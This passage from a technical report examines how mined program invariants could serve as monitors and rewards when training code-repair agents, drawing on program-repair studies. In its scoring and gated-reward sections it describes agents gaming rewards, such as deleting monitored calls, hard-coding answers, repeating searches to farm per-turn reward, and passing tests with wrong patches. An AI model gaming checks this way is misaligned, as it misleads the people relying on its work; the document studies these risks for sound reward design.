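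Nobody seems to have measured how much this method improves mined invariants. The closest evidence is the Defects4J experiment by Arvan and colleagues, who checked properties mined from each faulty program against its repaired version. This is a weak test because the two versions usually share most of their code. The faulty `allocate` and the repair that starts from the left both satisfy the rule about the last share, and only an implementation that differs more would show that the rule is overfit.

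Training tasks usually come with one reference patch, so the other implementations would need another source, such as earlier rollouts that passed the tests. Rajan's audit suggests that a few percent of those rollouts would be wrong. If each implementation independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, a set of ten would include at least one wrong implementation about 40% of the time. That implementation could violate the property that would have exposed its error, which would remove the property from the mined set.

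Requiring a property to hold in at least eight of the ten implementations would reduce this risk. A valid property would then be lost only if at least three wrong implementations broke it, and a set of ten would contain that many wrong implementations only about 1% of the time. This estimate assumes independent errors, but solutions by the same model are likely to share mistakes and coding habits. If nine of the ten gave the spare cents to the left, the rule about the last share would meet the threshold.

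The comparison also works only at program points that the implementations share. Every version of `allocate` has an entry and an exit, but if one patch moves the rounding into a new helper function, that helper has no counterpart in the other versions. The method therefore suits a project's public functions better than the internal steps of a repair.

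## How could mined invariants be turned into a reward?

Mined invariants could guide the agent during a rollout while the tests still determine the final reward. Alternatively, they could change the final reward, but this requires much more accurate invariants. In both cases, a designer first has to choose which program to mine, when to run the monitors and how to score the results.

### Which program to mine

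The candidates are the faulty starting program, the reference patch and, later in training, earlier rollouts that passed the tests.

Most properties of the starting program describe behaviour that the agent should preserve, but some describe the bug. The reference patch helps to tell them apart. A designer can mine both versions, run every property on both with the full set of tests, and sort the properties by result. Suppose that the tests for `allocate` include the call from the bug report and one call with a total of 5 cents:

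| Starting program | Reference patch | Example | Use in a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| violated | held | The shares add up to `total` | Reward progress |
| held | held | There is one share per weight | Penalise regressions |
| held | violated | No share is rounded up | Discard |
| violated | violated | `total` is at least 60 | Discard |

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides tests in a similar way. Its step reward for code agents rises when a test that failed at the start begins to pass, and falls when a test that passed at the start begins to fail.

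The comparison cannot remove a rule that only reflects the reference patch's design, so passing rollouts with different designs would still be useful. There may also be no property that rewards progress. In the Defects4J experiment by Arvan and colleagues, Oca found no such property for 16 of the 25 bugs, although mining the repaired versions too might find more.

### When to check

If the monitors run only at submission, they give a more detailed outcome reward but cannot show which edit helped. Running them whenever the agent runs its own tests gives earlier feedback, but an agent that never tests its work gets none. Running them after every edit gives the most detail, but it also checks the program in half-finished states, such as after the agent has changed a function's parameters and before it has updated the callers.

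Checking every edit takes relatively little work. Cui and colleagues keep a second copy of each agent's environment, repeat every change to the project there and run the tests while the agent carries on. Their 9,600 rollouts averaged 47 turns and about four checks each, because the agents spent most turns reading, searching and running commands.

Each check should use a fixed set of inputs, because an agent that chose them could avoid violations by testing only easy cases.

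### How to score the results

Let *h* be the number of monitors that held, *v* the number that were violated, *u* the number that were never reached, and *N* the total. How the reward treats unreached monitors matters most when an edit removes a program point.

Suppose that ten monitors cover a project, six in `allocate` and four in the ledger. In the faulty program, only the monitor on the sum of the shares fails. The agent then replaces the call to `allocate` with the fixed list `[34, 33, 33]`, so execution no longer reaches six of the monitors:

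| Scoring rule | Formula | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reached monitors that held | *h* / (*h* + *v*) | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Share of all monitors that held | *h* / *N* | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Held minus violated | (*h* − *v*) / *N* | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average of the last known results | (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N* | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the last rule, *s* is 1 if a monitor held and 0 if it failed, and an unreached monitor keeps its previous value.

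Counting only reached monitors rewards the agent for deleting the call. The next two rules penalise the deletion, but they would also penalise a correct patch that moved the code of `allocate` into its caller. Keeping the last known result avoids both problems, but the agent could then break the moved code without triggering any monitor. A designer can reduce these problems by placing monitors on public functions that the tests call directly, and by dropping monitors that the reference patch does not reach. Some program repair tools already record the same three outcomes for each invariant.

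A monitor can also disappear because it no longer fits the edited code. Oca inserts its probes into the source code, so a reward based on it would require inserting them again after each edit. If a probe does not compile, Oca removes it and tries again. If errors remain after a set number of attempts, it restores the whole file without probes. Renaming one field could therefore remove every monitor in a file, and the scorer should record this case separately from one where no test called the function.

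### How to weight the properties

If each property has a weight *w*, the monitor score *M* is a weighted average:

*M* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

If every invariant has equal weight, the score depends heavily on how many invariants the miner reports. For the Hudi data platform, Daikon reported 312,607 invariants and Oca reported 332. Giving each program point the same total weight would stop a few functions with thousands of invariants from dominating the score.

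Another option is to weight each property by its estimated probability of being valid. On the call from the bug report, the faulty `allocate` breaks one of the six mined properties (the sum), and the repaired version also breaks one (ascending order), so both score 0.83 with equal weights. If a classifier assigns 0.8 to each of the three valid properties and 0.3 to each of the three false ones, the faulty version scores 2.5/3.3, or 0.76, and the repaired version scores 3.0/3.3, or 0.91.

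An average can also hide a serious error among many successful checks. Cui and colleagues address this problem for tests with the following score:

score = *p* − 0.1 × [*b* > 0] − 0.5*b*

Here *p* is the share of initially failing tests that now pass, and *b* is the share of initially passing tests that now fail. The term in brackets is 1 if any test has regressed and 0 otherwise. Without it, breaking one test out of 1,000 would lower the reward by only 0.0005.

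A fixed penalty of this kind is risky with mined invariants. If a correct patch has an independent 10% chance of breaking each false invariant, it avoids the penalty 15% of the time when there are 18 false invariants and about once in 3,000 times when there are 76.

The monitors also need an overall weight relative to the tests. When Cui and colleagues raised the weights of their step rewards, performance first improved and then declined. Too much weight on test progress did more harm than too much weight on finding the relevant files. Their signal came from the project's real tests, so invariants that are less reliable than those tests would probably need a smaller weight.

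### How many false invariants a score can tolerate

Suppose that a miner reports 100 invariants and 76 are false, the rate in the sample of Daikon's output that Arvan and colleagues inspected. A correct patch breaks no valid invariants and a tenth of the false ones, or 7.6 on average. A wrong patch breaks three valid invariants and two false ones. With equal weights, the wrong patch gets the higher score:

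| False invariants out of 100 | Correct patch | Wrong patch |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | 0.924 | 0.950 |
| 18 | 0.982 | 0.893 |

The second row uses Oca's rate of false invariants and keeps the shares of valid and false invariants that each patch breaks. The wrong patch still breaks 12.5% of the valid invariants, now about 10 of 82, so it scores lower than the correct patch.

Let *f* be the share of invariants that are false, and *a* the share of these that the correct patch breaks. The wrong patch breaks a share *b* of the valid invariants and a share *c* of the false ones. The scores are:

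correct patch = 1 − *af*

wrong patch = 1 − *b*(1 − *f*) − *cf*

If *a* is greater than *c*, the correct patch scores higher only when

*f* < *b* / (*a* + *b* − *c*)

In this example, the limit is 63%. If both patches broke the same share of false invariants, the correct patch would score higher whenever any valid invariants remained, so false invariants reverse the ranking only if correct patches break more of them than wrong patches do. Correct patches plausibly do break more, because a real repair changes the program's behaviour on many inputs, while a patch that hard-codes one answer changes little of it.

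Discarding the invariants that the reference patch breaks would help. Suppose this removes 8 of the 76 false invariants, and another correct patch breaks two of those that remain. The correct patch then scores 90/92, or 0.978. The wrong patch scores 0.946 if it still breaks five, or 0.967 if the filter removed both of the false invariants that patch broke. The correct patch now ranks first even though 74% of the remaining invariants are false, but this ranking depends on the correct patch behaving much like the reference patch.

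### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Step rewards can teach an agent to make progress repeatedly without finishing. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. If the rider is rewarded for moving toward the goal and not penalised for moving away, riding in circles earns more reward than arriving. In a 1998 experiment quoted in the slides, a simulated bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A code agent rewarded whenever a monitored invariant changed from violated to held could similarly keep breaking and repairing the same function.

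Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of step reward that avoids this problem. It starts with a *potential* Φ, a number assigned to each state, such as the share of monitors that currently hold. An action that takes the agent from state *s* to state *s*′ earns the following extra reward:

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the extra reward is simply the change in potential, so breaking a property costs exactly as much as repairing it earns. Over three steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

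(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derived the general result for a rollout of *N* steps:

shaped total = original total + γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

Every rollout of a task begins in the same state, so the potential of the first state cannot affect which policy is best, but the potential of the final state can, because the agent's actions determine that state. In an example from Grześ, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worse ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

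Grześ's solution is to set the potential to 0 wherever a rollout stops. A code agent's rollout stops either when it submits or when it reaches the step limit.

Consider two rollouts that both pass the tests, although only rollout A is correct. The potential is the share of ten monitors that hold, and γ is 1:

| | Rollout A: correct | Rollout B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Potential at the start | 0.7 | 0.7 |
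| Potential after the first edit | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Potential after the second edit | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Potential after submission | 0 | 0 |
| Step rewards | +0.2, +0.1, −1.0 | −0.1, +0.2, −0.8 |
| Sum of the step rewards | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Total with a test reward of 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The monitors distinguish the two rollouts at every step, but the total rewards are equal. If submission did not reset the potential, the correct patch would total 1.3 and the wrong one 1.1, so training would favor the correct patch. But if the monitors were inaccurate, the wrong patch could have the higher total instead.

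Potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, so it cannot repair a final reward that accepts wrong code. If a wrong patch passes the tests, a policy that writes it can still be among the best. The same guarantee makes shaping the safest use for unreliable invariants, because they can slow training but cannot make a wrong patch the best choice if it fails the tests. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward may change which policies are best, unless the task meets further conditions.

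Shaping can speed up learning by helping the agent recognize promising states. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping has the same effect as including the potentials in the learner's initial estimates of future reward. Klassen suggests choosing a potential close to the reward the best policy could still earn. For a code agent rewarded only by tests, this is its chance of eventually passing them. A designer could fit the monitors' weights to earlier rollouts so that the score predicts this chance.

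Shaping has no effect if the training method compares only rollouts' total rewards. In the example, it subtracts 0.7 from every total in the group, so the advantages stay the same. For shaping to matter, the method has to credit each step separately. Cui and colleagues do this by adding each step's change in potential, plus a fraction of later changes, to the rollout's advantage. An edit that repairs every target test without breaking others receives 0.2, and the action just before it receives 0.036.

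Their formulas do not reset the final potential to 0, so the guarantee does not apply. This probably matters less for them than it would for mined invariants, because most of their potential comes from the same tests as the final reward. A potential based on mined invariants could be higher for a patch that does worse on the tests.

### Changing the final reward

To make a wrong patch that passes the tests less attractive, the monitors have to affect the final reward. Let *T* be 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and let *M* be the monitor score at submission. Applying four possible rules to the two patches from the 100-invariant example gives these rewards:

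| Use of the monitors | Final reward | Correct / wrong, 76 false | Correct / wrong, 18 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them to the test score | *T* + 0.2*M* | 1.185 / 1.190 | 1.196 / 1.179 |
| Add them only if the tests pass | *T* × (1 + 0.2*M*) | 1.185 / 1.190 | 1.196 / 1.179 |
| Require a minimum monitor score | *T* if *M* ≥ 0.94, otherwise 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Select rollouts for review | *T* until a reviewer changes it | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

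**Adding the monitors to the test score** is the only one of the four rules that gives failed rollouts different rewards, so it can help with hard tasks where every attempt fails. The weight of 0.2 ensures that a rollout that passes the tests always scores higher than one that fails them.

But even a small weight can have a large effect, because some training methods divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four rollouts pass the tests, three with the correct patch and one with the wrong patch, and 76 of the invariants are false. The wrong patch's reward is only 0.004 above the average, but after the division its advantage is about 1.73, while each correct patch gets −0.58. Reducing the weight from 0.2 to 0.02 would not change these advantages. Cui and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the advantage from the test results alone and adding the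 step credit afterwards.

Simply adding per-turn rewards to the final reward can fail badly, as Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*. They trained a small model on GitHub issues and gave it up to 0.4 per turn for correctly formatted actions, successful tool calls and its choice of tools. The final reward was 10 for solving the issue, 0 for submitting a patch that failed the tests and -2 for not submitting. An agent that never submitted could therefore total 4 after the penalty by collecting 6 over the maximum of 15 turns, while one that submitted a failed patch after five turns would get at most 2. In some runs, the model repeated a search command until it ran out of turns. The share of tasks on which it submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4% after 100 training steps.

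These rewards were for using tools, which has little to do with repairing the program. Mined invariants are more closely related to repair, and rewarding changes in their score would avoid the incentive to prolong a rollout. Still, the result suggests that rewards that are easy to earn are risky when the agent almost never solves the task.

Sun and colleagues prevented the collapse with a gate that gave step rewards only if the agent submitted a patch that changed the project. The share of tasks with a submission rose to 93.8% after 75 training steps, but the share of issues solved stayed at 0.2%. The model therefore learned to finish its attempts but did not get better at repairing code. A looser gate that ignored whether the agent submitted led to another collapse, and a strict gate that required a solved issue led to slower improvement.

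The reward can also count the monitors only when a rollout passes the tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* recommends this kind of correctness filter for code generation and program repair, so that secondary rewards cannot compensate for failed tests. However, all failed rollouts then get 0, so the monitors no longer help with tasks that the agent has yet to solve.

Using the monitors as a gate for the tests serves the opposite purpose of rejecting wrong patches that pass. False invariants do the most harm here. The threshold of 0.94 rejects the correct patch and accepts the wrong one when there are 76 false invariants, but judges both correctly when there are 18. A designer would need to check the threshold on patches of known quality before using it in training.

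**Selecting rollouts for review.** The monitors can instead flag suspicious rollouts for a person or another program to examine. A false invariant then wastes a reviewer's time but does not reduce the reward for correct code. If the reviewer finds an error, they can usually add a test that exposes it, judging by Rajan's audit. The new test improves the reward for later rollouts.

Human review of rule violations is slow, even when the rules are handwritten. In *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation*, Shen, Yaseen and colleagues (2025) inspected 240 distinct violations of rules for using Python and its libraries. They found that about 43% were false alarms, and estimated that inspecting, repairing and reporting the violations took 200 hours, or 50 minutes each.

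In the earlier example based on Open-SWE-Traces, the monitors would flag 72 of 1,000 passing rollouts, 23 of them wrong. Reviewing all 72 would take about 60 hours at the same pace. One false invariant may cause many of the flags, so reviewers could save time by grouping rollouts by the invariant they broke and discarding any invariant they find to be false.

### What checking thousands of rollouts costs

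The 9,600 rollouts by Cui and colleagues can be used to estimate how long checking would take. They needed 38,330 checks, each of which took 1.79 seconds to repeat the agent's changes and 7.31 seconds to run the tests.

Monitors would slow the tests down. Shen and colleagues ran the tests of 1,463 Python projects while monitoring 73 rules, and the tests took 5.78 times as long in the median project and 12.33 times as long on average. Applying these factors to the test time gives:

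| Check after each edit | Time per check | Total for 9,600 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without monitors | 9 seconds | 97 hours |
| Tests with the median slowdown | 44 seconds | 470 hours |
| Tests with the average slowdown | 92 seconds | 980 hours |

For comparison, generating the text in these rollouts took about 870 hours. The checks run on CPUs, which are often idle during training, while text generation needs more expensive GPUs.

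A large laboratory has far more computing capacity. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses to run agents. One unit of the system has about 30,000 processor cores and creates around 3 million isolated environments a day. If each check used four cores, even 980 hours of checks would take about 0.5% of the unit's daily capacity.

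Delay could be a bigger problem than capacity. Without monitors, running the checks alongside the agent added only about 2 seconds to each rollout. Each rollout had four checks over about 327 seconds of text generation, or roughly one every 80 seconds. A 44-second check would usually finish before the next one was due, but 92-second checks would form a queue. To avoid this, the designer could check fewer edits or monitor only the functions near the change.

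These estimates are rough. Shen and colleagues monitored 73 handwritten rules about library use, and thousands of mined properties could slow a program more or less than those rules did. The slowdown also varied enormously between projects, reaching as much as 849-fold. A training set would need a time limit for each check and a way to exclude projects that exceed it.

Mining invariants could cost more than checking them. Cui and colleagues trained their issue-repair agent on 1,952 tasks. At Oca's average of $5 and 51 minutes per project, mining each task once would cost about $9,800 and take 1,660 hours of computing time. Tasks from the same repository could share some of this work, because most functions do not change between versions.

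## Did invariants help when program repair tools searched with them?

Before language models could edit whole projects, researchers built tools that repaired programs by trying many small edits. These tools scored partly repaired programs to choose which to keep, and several groups added information from mined invariants or recorded values to the score. These experiments are the closest earlier trial of a reward based on mined invariants. The invariants made the score more detailed, but repairs did not clearly increase in the one direct comparison. Invariants worked better for checking finished patches, but only if the developers' own fix was available.

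### How GenProg scores a patch

GenProg, the best known of these tools, starts with a faulty program, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and tests that already pass. It creates a population of candidate patches, often 40, by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the program. It keeps the patches with the best scores, combines and changes them, and repeats until a patch passes every test or the search runs out of rounds. Unlike a reinforcement learning policy, GenProg learns nothing from one bug that it can use on the next.

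The score is a weighted count of the tests that a patch passes. Fast, Le Goues and colleagues (2010), in *Designing Better Fitness Functions for Automated Program Repair*, describe a version that gives 1 point for each test that passed at the start and 10 for each that failed. Suppose that the three recorded calls to `allocate` are the passing tests and the call from the bug report is the failing one:

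| Patch | Result for `allocate(100, [1, 1, 1])` | Recorded calls passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only a comment | `[33, 33, 33]` | 3 | 3 |
| Gives the spare cent to the last share | `[33, 33, 34]` | 3 | 3 |
| Gives the spare cent to the first share | `[34, 33, 33]` | 3 | 13 |
| Returns an empty list | `[]` | 0 | 0 |

The second patch solves half the problem but scores no better than one that only changes a comment. Researchers call a large group of different patches with equal scores a *plateau*. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) reports that most bugs in GenProg's main benchmark had only one failing test. Plateaus were common as a result, because with one failing test no patch can score between the original program and a finished repair, so the scores can't guide the search.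 A simpler tool that searched at random reportedly found patches faster than GenProg did.

### Most of the passing patches were wrong

GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of the 105 bugs in this benchmark. Qi and colleagues found that for 37 of the 55, no reported patch produced the right output even on the tests used in the search. Some test scripts had checked only that the program exited without an error code. For the other 18 bugs, at least one patch produced the right output on those tests, but GenProg had correctly repaired only 2 of them.

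Of the 110 passing patches, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and it found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3. They also wrote tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches and ran GenProg again with those tests included. It found no patches, so the added tests ruled out wrong patches without helping the search find correct ones.

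Results were less extreme on small programs. *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested GenProg on hundreds of faulty student programs, each with two independent test suites. The median patch passed all the tests used to find it but only 83.3% of those in the other suite. Test suites with lower coverage led to worse patches. When a program had few faults, GenProg was more likely to break working behaviour than to repair anything.

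A better score could therefore guide the search across plateaus and steer it away from wrong patches that pass the tests. These possible benefits match the two claims for rewarding code agents with invariants.

### A score learned from known repairs

Fast and colleagues tried to make the score reflect how far a patch was from a correct repair. They recorded *predicates*, which are simple conditions on a program's values, such as those in its `if` statements. For each predicate *P*, they used three quantities:

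- Failure(*P*) is the probability that a run fails if *P* is true.
- Context(*P*) is the probability that a run fails if it reaches the line where *P* is checked.
- Increase(*P*) is the difference, Failure(*P*) − Context(*P*).

One example is the predicate "rounding down has left a spare cent" in `allocate`. All four tests reach this line and one fails, so Context is 0.25. The predicate is true only in the failing test, so Failure is 1 and Increase is 0.75. A high Increase suggests that the predicate is related to the bug.

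Fast and colleagues sorted the predicates into six sets, including those that raise the probability of failure and those that are true only in successful runs. They then measured how each patch changed these sets. One such measurement is the number of predicates that used to predict failure but no longer appear in failing runs. The score combined the measurements *f* with learned weights *c*:

score = *c*₀ + *c*₁*f*₁ + … + *c*ₙ*f*ₙ

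To learn the weights, the researchers needed to know the right answer. They took 14 known repairs for a bug in a small web server, generated 1,772 variants of the program, and measured how many edits separated each variant from the nearest repair. Linear regression then chose the weights that best predicted this distance. The following table gives the correlation between each score and the distance:

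| Score | Correlation with distance to a repair |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.01 |
| Tests, weighted 1 and 10 | 0.04 |
| Tests, with learned weights | 0.43 |
| Predicates and tests, with learned weights | 0.65 |

Nearly two-thirds of the rise from 0.04 to 0.65 came from reweighting the tests, and the rest came from the predicates. Surprisingly, each test that the original program passed had a learned weight of −3.7. Fast and colleagues suggest that this helps the search move away from the original program. In a reward for a code agent, the same weight would encourage the agent to break working features, so a score that tracks the distance to a repair can still be a bad thing to maximise.

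Fast and colleagues also measured only the score. They did not run a search with it, so they did not show that searching with it finds more repairs. They tested the learned weights on variants left out of the regression, but these came from the same program and had the same 14 repairs as targets. Anyone using the method on a new bug would first need several repairs for that bug.

Even on this program, the score was noisy. In a further test, it changed by an average of only 0.01 for each additional edit between a variant and a repair, while its standard deviation across variants was 0.12. The trend was clear in averages over many variants, but the score would often have ranked the worse of two individual patches higher.

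### Rewarding patches for being different

Nine years later, Ding, Lyu and colleagues used mined invariants in a working search (*Leveraging Program Invariants to Promote Population Diversity in Search-Based Automatic Program Repair*, 2019). Their method needs no known repairs. It runs Daikon once on the faulty program, using only the tests that already pass, and keeps the invariants at method entries and exits. Those points usually survive an edit, while points in the middle of a method may disappear.

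Each candidate patch then gets an *invariant profile*, a string of digits with the following meanings:

- 0 means that the invariant held every time execution reached it.
- 1 means that it failed at least once.
- 2 means that execution never reached it.

The profile has two digits per invariant, one for the tests that initially passed and one for those that initially failed. A patch's *diversity score* is the sum, over every other patch in the population that compiles and finishes in time, of the number of digits in which the two profiles differ.

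Here are the profiles of the four patches to `allocate`, using three mined properties. In each group of three digits, the first stands for the sum of the shares, the second for the number of shares and the third for their ascending order:

| Patch | Recorded calls | Call from the bug report | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only a comment | 000 | 100 | 6 |
| Gives the spare cent to the last share | 000 | 000 | 6 |
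| Gives the spare cent to the first share | 000 | 001 | 8 |
| Returns an empty list | 110 | 110 | 12 |

The profiles distinguish all four patches, but the diversity score does not measure whether a violation is good or bad. The empty list gets the highest score because it behaves least like the others. The second patch satisfies every property, yet it gets the same score as the changed comment. Ding and colleagues also tried to maximise the number of tests passed, but they treated this as a separate goal from diversity, so a patch that failed many tests could survive by being unusual.

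Their experiment therefore rewarded variety among patches rather than keeping invariants true, in the hope that a more varied population would be less likely to get stuck. This has an advantage when many invariants are false because, as Ding and colleagues point out, breaking a false invariant on the same input still shows that the program's behaviour has changed.

The comparison with ordinary GenProg used 59 faulty student programs of fewer than 30 lines, with 10 random seeds per search. The scores became more detailed. The median number of distinct scores among 40 patches rose from about 3.5 to 6, or from 0.088 to 0.150 as a share of the population. The patches also varied more in behavior.

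The new method repaired bugs about as often as GenProg. Both failed on 53 of the 59 bugs in every run. On the other six, GenProg succeeded in 39 of 60 runs (65%) and the new method in 40 (67%), a difference that is not statistically significant. The new method was not significantly faster at finding repairs either.

This result is only weak evidence against invariants. With 60 runs per method, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 15 percentage points to a gain of about 19, even if we treat every run as independent. There was also little room for improvement, because GenProg already repaired four of the six bugs in at least 80% of runs. For the other 53 bugs, Ding and colleagues suggest that the search space may have contained few acceptable repairs, or none. GenProg can only delete and copy existing statements, so no scoring method can help it fix a bug that needs another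 kind of edit.

Using invariants usually slowed the search modestly. On 10 bugs from larger Java projects, the median running time rose by 19%. One search took almost 11 times as long, probably because Daikon reported an unusually large number of invariants for that program.

### Did the invariants lead to more correct patches?

The 2019 study checked its repairs only against the available tests. Ding (2020), in *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair*, checked patches for four of the six repaired bugs against a second test suite that the search had not used. Of the 26 patches found with invariants, 13 passed this second suite, compared with 12 of 25 for GenProg.

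Whether patches passed held-out tests depended mostly on the bug. For one bug, all 14 patches from the two methods failed a held-out test, and for another, all 8 passed. Ding concludes that the strength of the tests probably matters more than the search strategy. This makes sense because both methods stopped as soon as a patch passed the tests, and neither used invariants to decide whether to accept it.

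The final patches were not more diverse either, even though the diversity score had made the population more varied during the search. For three of the four bugs, neither the invariants nor a set of automatically generated tests showed any difference in behaviour between the patches.

### Scoring the values directly

A related method improved the search. *A Novel Fitness Function for Automated Program Repair* (De Souza, Le Goues and Camilo-Junior, 2018) recorded the values of numeric variables that influence loops and conditions, and compared the values in each patched program with those in the original. On tests that already passed, a patch earned credit for leaving the values unchanged. On a test that still failed, it could earn partial credit for changing values near the suspected fault. This credit made up 30% of the final score, and GenProg's usual test score made up the rest.

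This produced fewer ties. For Gzip, a compression program, the share of patches with the same score as another patch in the population fell from 99% to 80%. The method also succeeded in more runs:

| Programs | Runs per method | Successful with GenProg's score | Successful with the new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student programs | 2,840 | 637 (22.4%) | 692 (24.4%) |
| Three real projects | 370 | 137 (37.0%) | 158 (42.7%) |

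Overall, the new score led to repairs for 65 bugs instead of 61. De Souza and colleagues also report large gains in speed, including a 63-fold gain for Wireshark, a network analyser. The Wireshark figure is hard to interpret because it relies on an average of 1,104 evaluations for GenProg's score, although the researchers limited each run to 400. As in the first study by Ding and colleagues, a successful run only had to pass the available tests, so some of the additional repairs may be wrong.

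This score may have produced the better result because it favours patches that preserve behaviour where the program works and change it where the program fails, while the diversity score favours any unusual behaviour. The experiment was also several times larger, so it could detect a smaller improvement. The two studies differ in too many other ways to tell which reason matters more. Still, a reward for code agents would be more like this score than the diversity score, since it would also treat some changes in behaviour as progress and others as regressions.

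### Properties that people wrote or programs enforced

Repair tools have had more success with properties that developers wrote. *Automated Fixing of Programs with Contracts* (Pei, Furia and colleagues, 2014) presents AutoFix, which repairs programs in Eiffel, a language whose users routinely write preconditions and postconditions. AutoFix uses these contracts to detect faults, then looks for conditions that differ between passing and failing runs to decide where and how to change the code.

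AutoFix repaired a library function that moves a list element to the left of a cursor. The function saved the cursor's position, removed the element, and returned to the saved position. If the element came before the cursor, removing it shifted every later element by one place, so the saved position was wrong. A contract was violated only when this position fell outside the list. AutoFix added code that subtracts one from the saved position if the element came before it. This also corrected the cases where the wrong position was still inside the list, which no contract covered.

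AutoFix produced patches that passed all tests for 86 of just over 200 faults (42%). Pei and colleagues judged 51 of the 86 to be genuine corrections, a much higher proportion than GenProg's 2 in 18, although the bugs and languages were different. The other 35 show that even handwritten contracts allow patches that may change a program's intended behavior.

ClearView, a tool that Qi and colleagues discuss, also uses mined invariants to make repairs directly. It learns invariants from successful runs and changes a running program to enforce them when an attack would break them. It successfully patched 9 of 10 security vulnerabilities, and at least 4 of the patches were correct. The invariants only had to keep the program running safely during an attack, which is easier than specifying what the program should compute.

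### Comparing a patch with the developers' fix

Invariants can also help after the search, by identifying wrong patches that passed the tests. Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues (2023), in *Invalidator*, do this with the help of the reference patch. Their tool runs Daikon on the faulty program, the reference version and the patched program, keeping the results from passing and failing tests separate. It rejects a patch in either of two cases:

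1. An invariant appears in both the faulty and reference versions on the passing tests, but not in the patched version. The patch may have broken something that worked.
2. An invariant appears in the faulty version on the failing tests but not in the reference version, and the patched version still has it. The patch may have kept the bug.

If neither rule applies, a separate classifier compares the text of the three programs. The full collection contains 885 patches for real Java bugs, but Le-Cong and colleagues used most of them to train and tune this classifier. They measured performance on the remaining 139, of which 109 were wrong and 30 correct:

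| Method | Wrong patches rejected (of 109) | Correct patches rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Reject any difference from the reference invariants | 59 | 7 |
| Invalidator's two rules | 56 | 2 |
| Random tests based on the reference version | 70 | 5 |
| Invalidator's two rules and its classifier | 86 | 3 |

The two rules caught 51% of the wrong patches with a precision of 97% (56 of 58 rejections). Using the faulty version as well as the reference version helped, because rejecting every difference from the reference wrongly rejected 7 correct patches and caught only 3 more wrong ones. But ordinary tests generated from the reference version caught more wrong patches than the invariants did. The methods also caught different wrong patches, and together the full version of Invalidator, the generated tests and a third method caught 107 of the 109 wrong patches.

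In a bug known as Math-84, for example, a function in a Java mathematics library could loop forever. The function was supposed to repeat a step until its answer stopped improving. The developers added a check that stops the loop once the answer has converged. Kali instead inserted a return statement that always ends the function after one step. The failing test passed because the program no longer hung, but the function no longer worked correctly.

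Daikon found that the function increases the iteration count in both the faulty and reference versions. In Kali's patched version, it found that the count increases by exactly one. Le-Cong and colleagues' tool treats this difference as a sign of a wrong patch.

A monitor would have missed the error, and a reward that checks a fixed list of invariants would give this patch full marks. The invariant mined from the reference version requires only that the count increase, and Kali's patch increases it by one on every call. The tool detected the problem only because it mined the patched program again and found a stricter property in place of the original. To catch the error, a fixed list would also need a property that some call must satisfy, such as "at least one test takes more than one step".

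Another of the tool's successes, on a bug called Math-58, looks more fragile. The tool rejected a wrong patch because it still passed a function an object of the same class as in the faulty version, whereas the developers' fix passed an object of a different class. The rejection was right, but it depended on how the developers organised their fix, so a correct patch that kept the original class would presumably fail the same check.

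### Using these methods to train code agents

Invalidator cannot help repair a new bug, because it needs a reference patch. Training tasks usually include one, however, and Le-Cong and colleagues propose using their tool to train repair models.

Its second rule also suggests that a reward could use invariants it would otherwise discard, by giving credit for breaking those that describe the bug as well as for keeping those that describe correct behaviour. For example, any correct repair of `allocate` has to break "no share is rounded up" on the call from the bug report, so an edit that still satisfies that invariant there has not fixed the bug. The two rules rejected 58 patches, 42 of them for keeping the bug and 24 for breaking working behaviour, with 8 rejected for both reasons.

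The 97% precision would not carry over to Open-SWE-Traces, where 2.3% of the passing rollouts were wrong, compared with more than three-quarters of the patches in the experiment. With so few wrong patches, the two rules would reject about 12 wrong patches and 65 correct ones per 1,000 passing rollouts, a precision of about 15%. This estimate is rough because the rules rejected 2 of only 30 correct patches in the experiment, which is compatible with a true rejection rate for correct patches of about 1% to 22%. But it suggests using such rules to select rollouts for review rather than to set their reward to zero.

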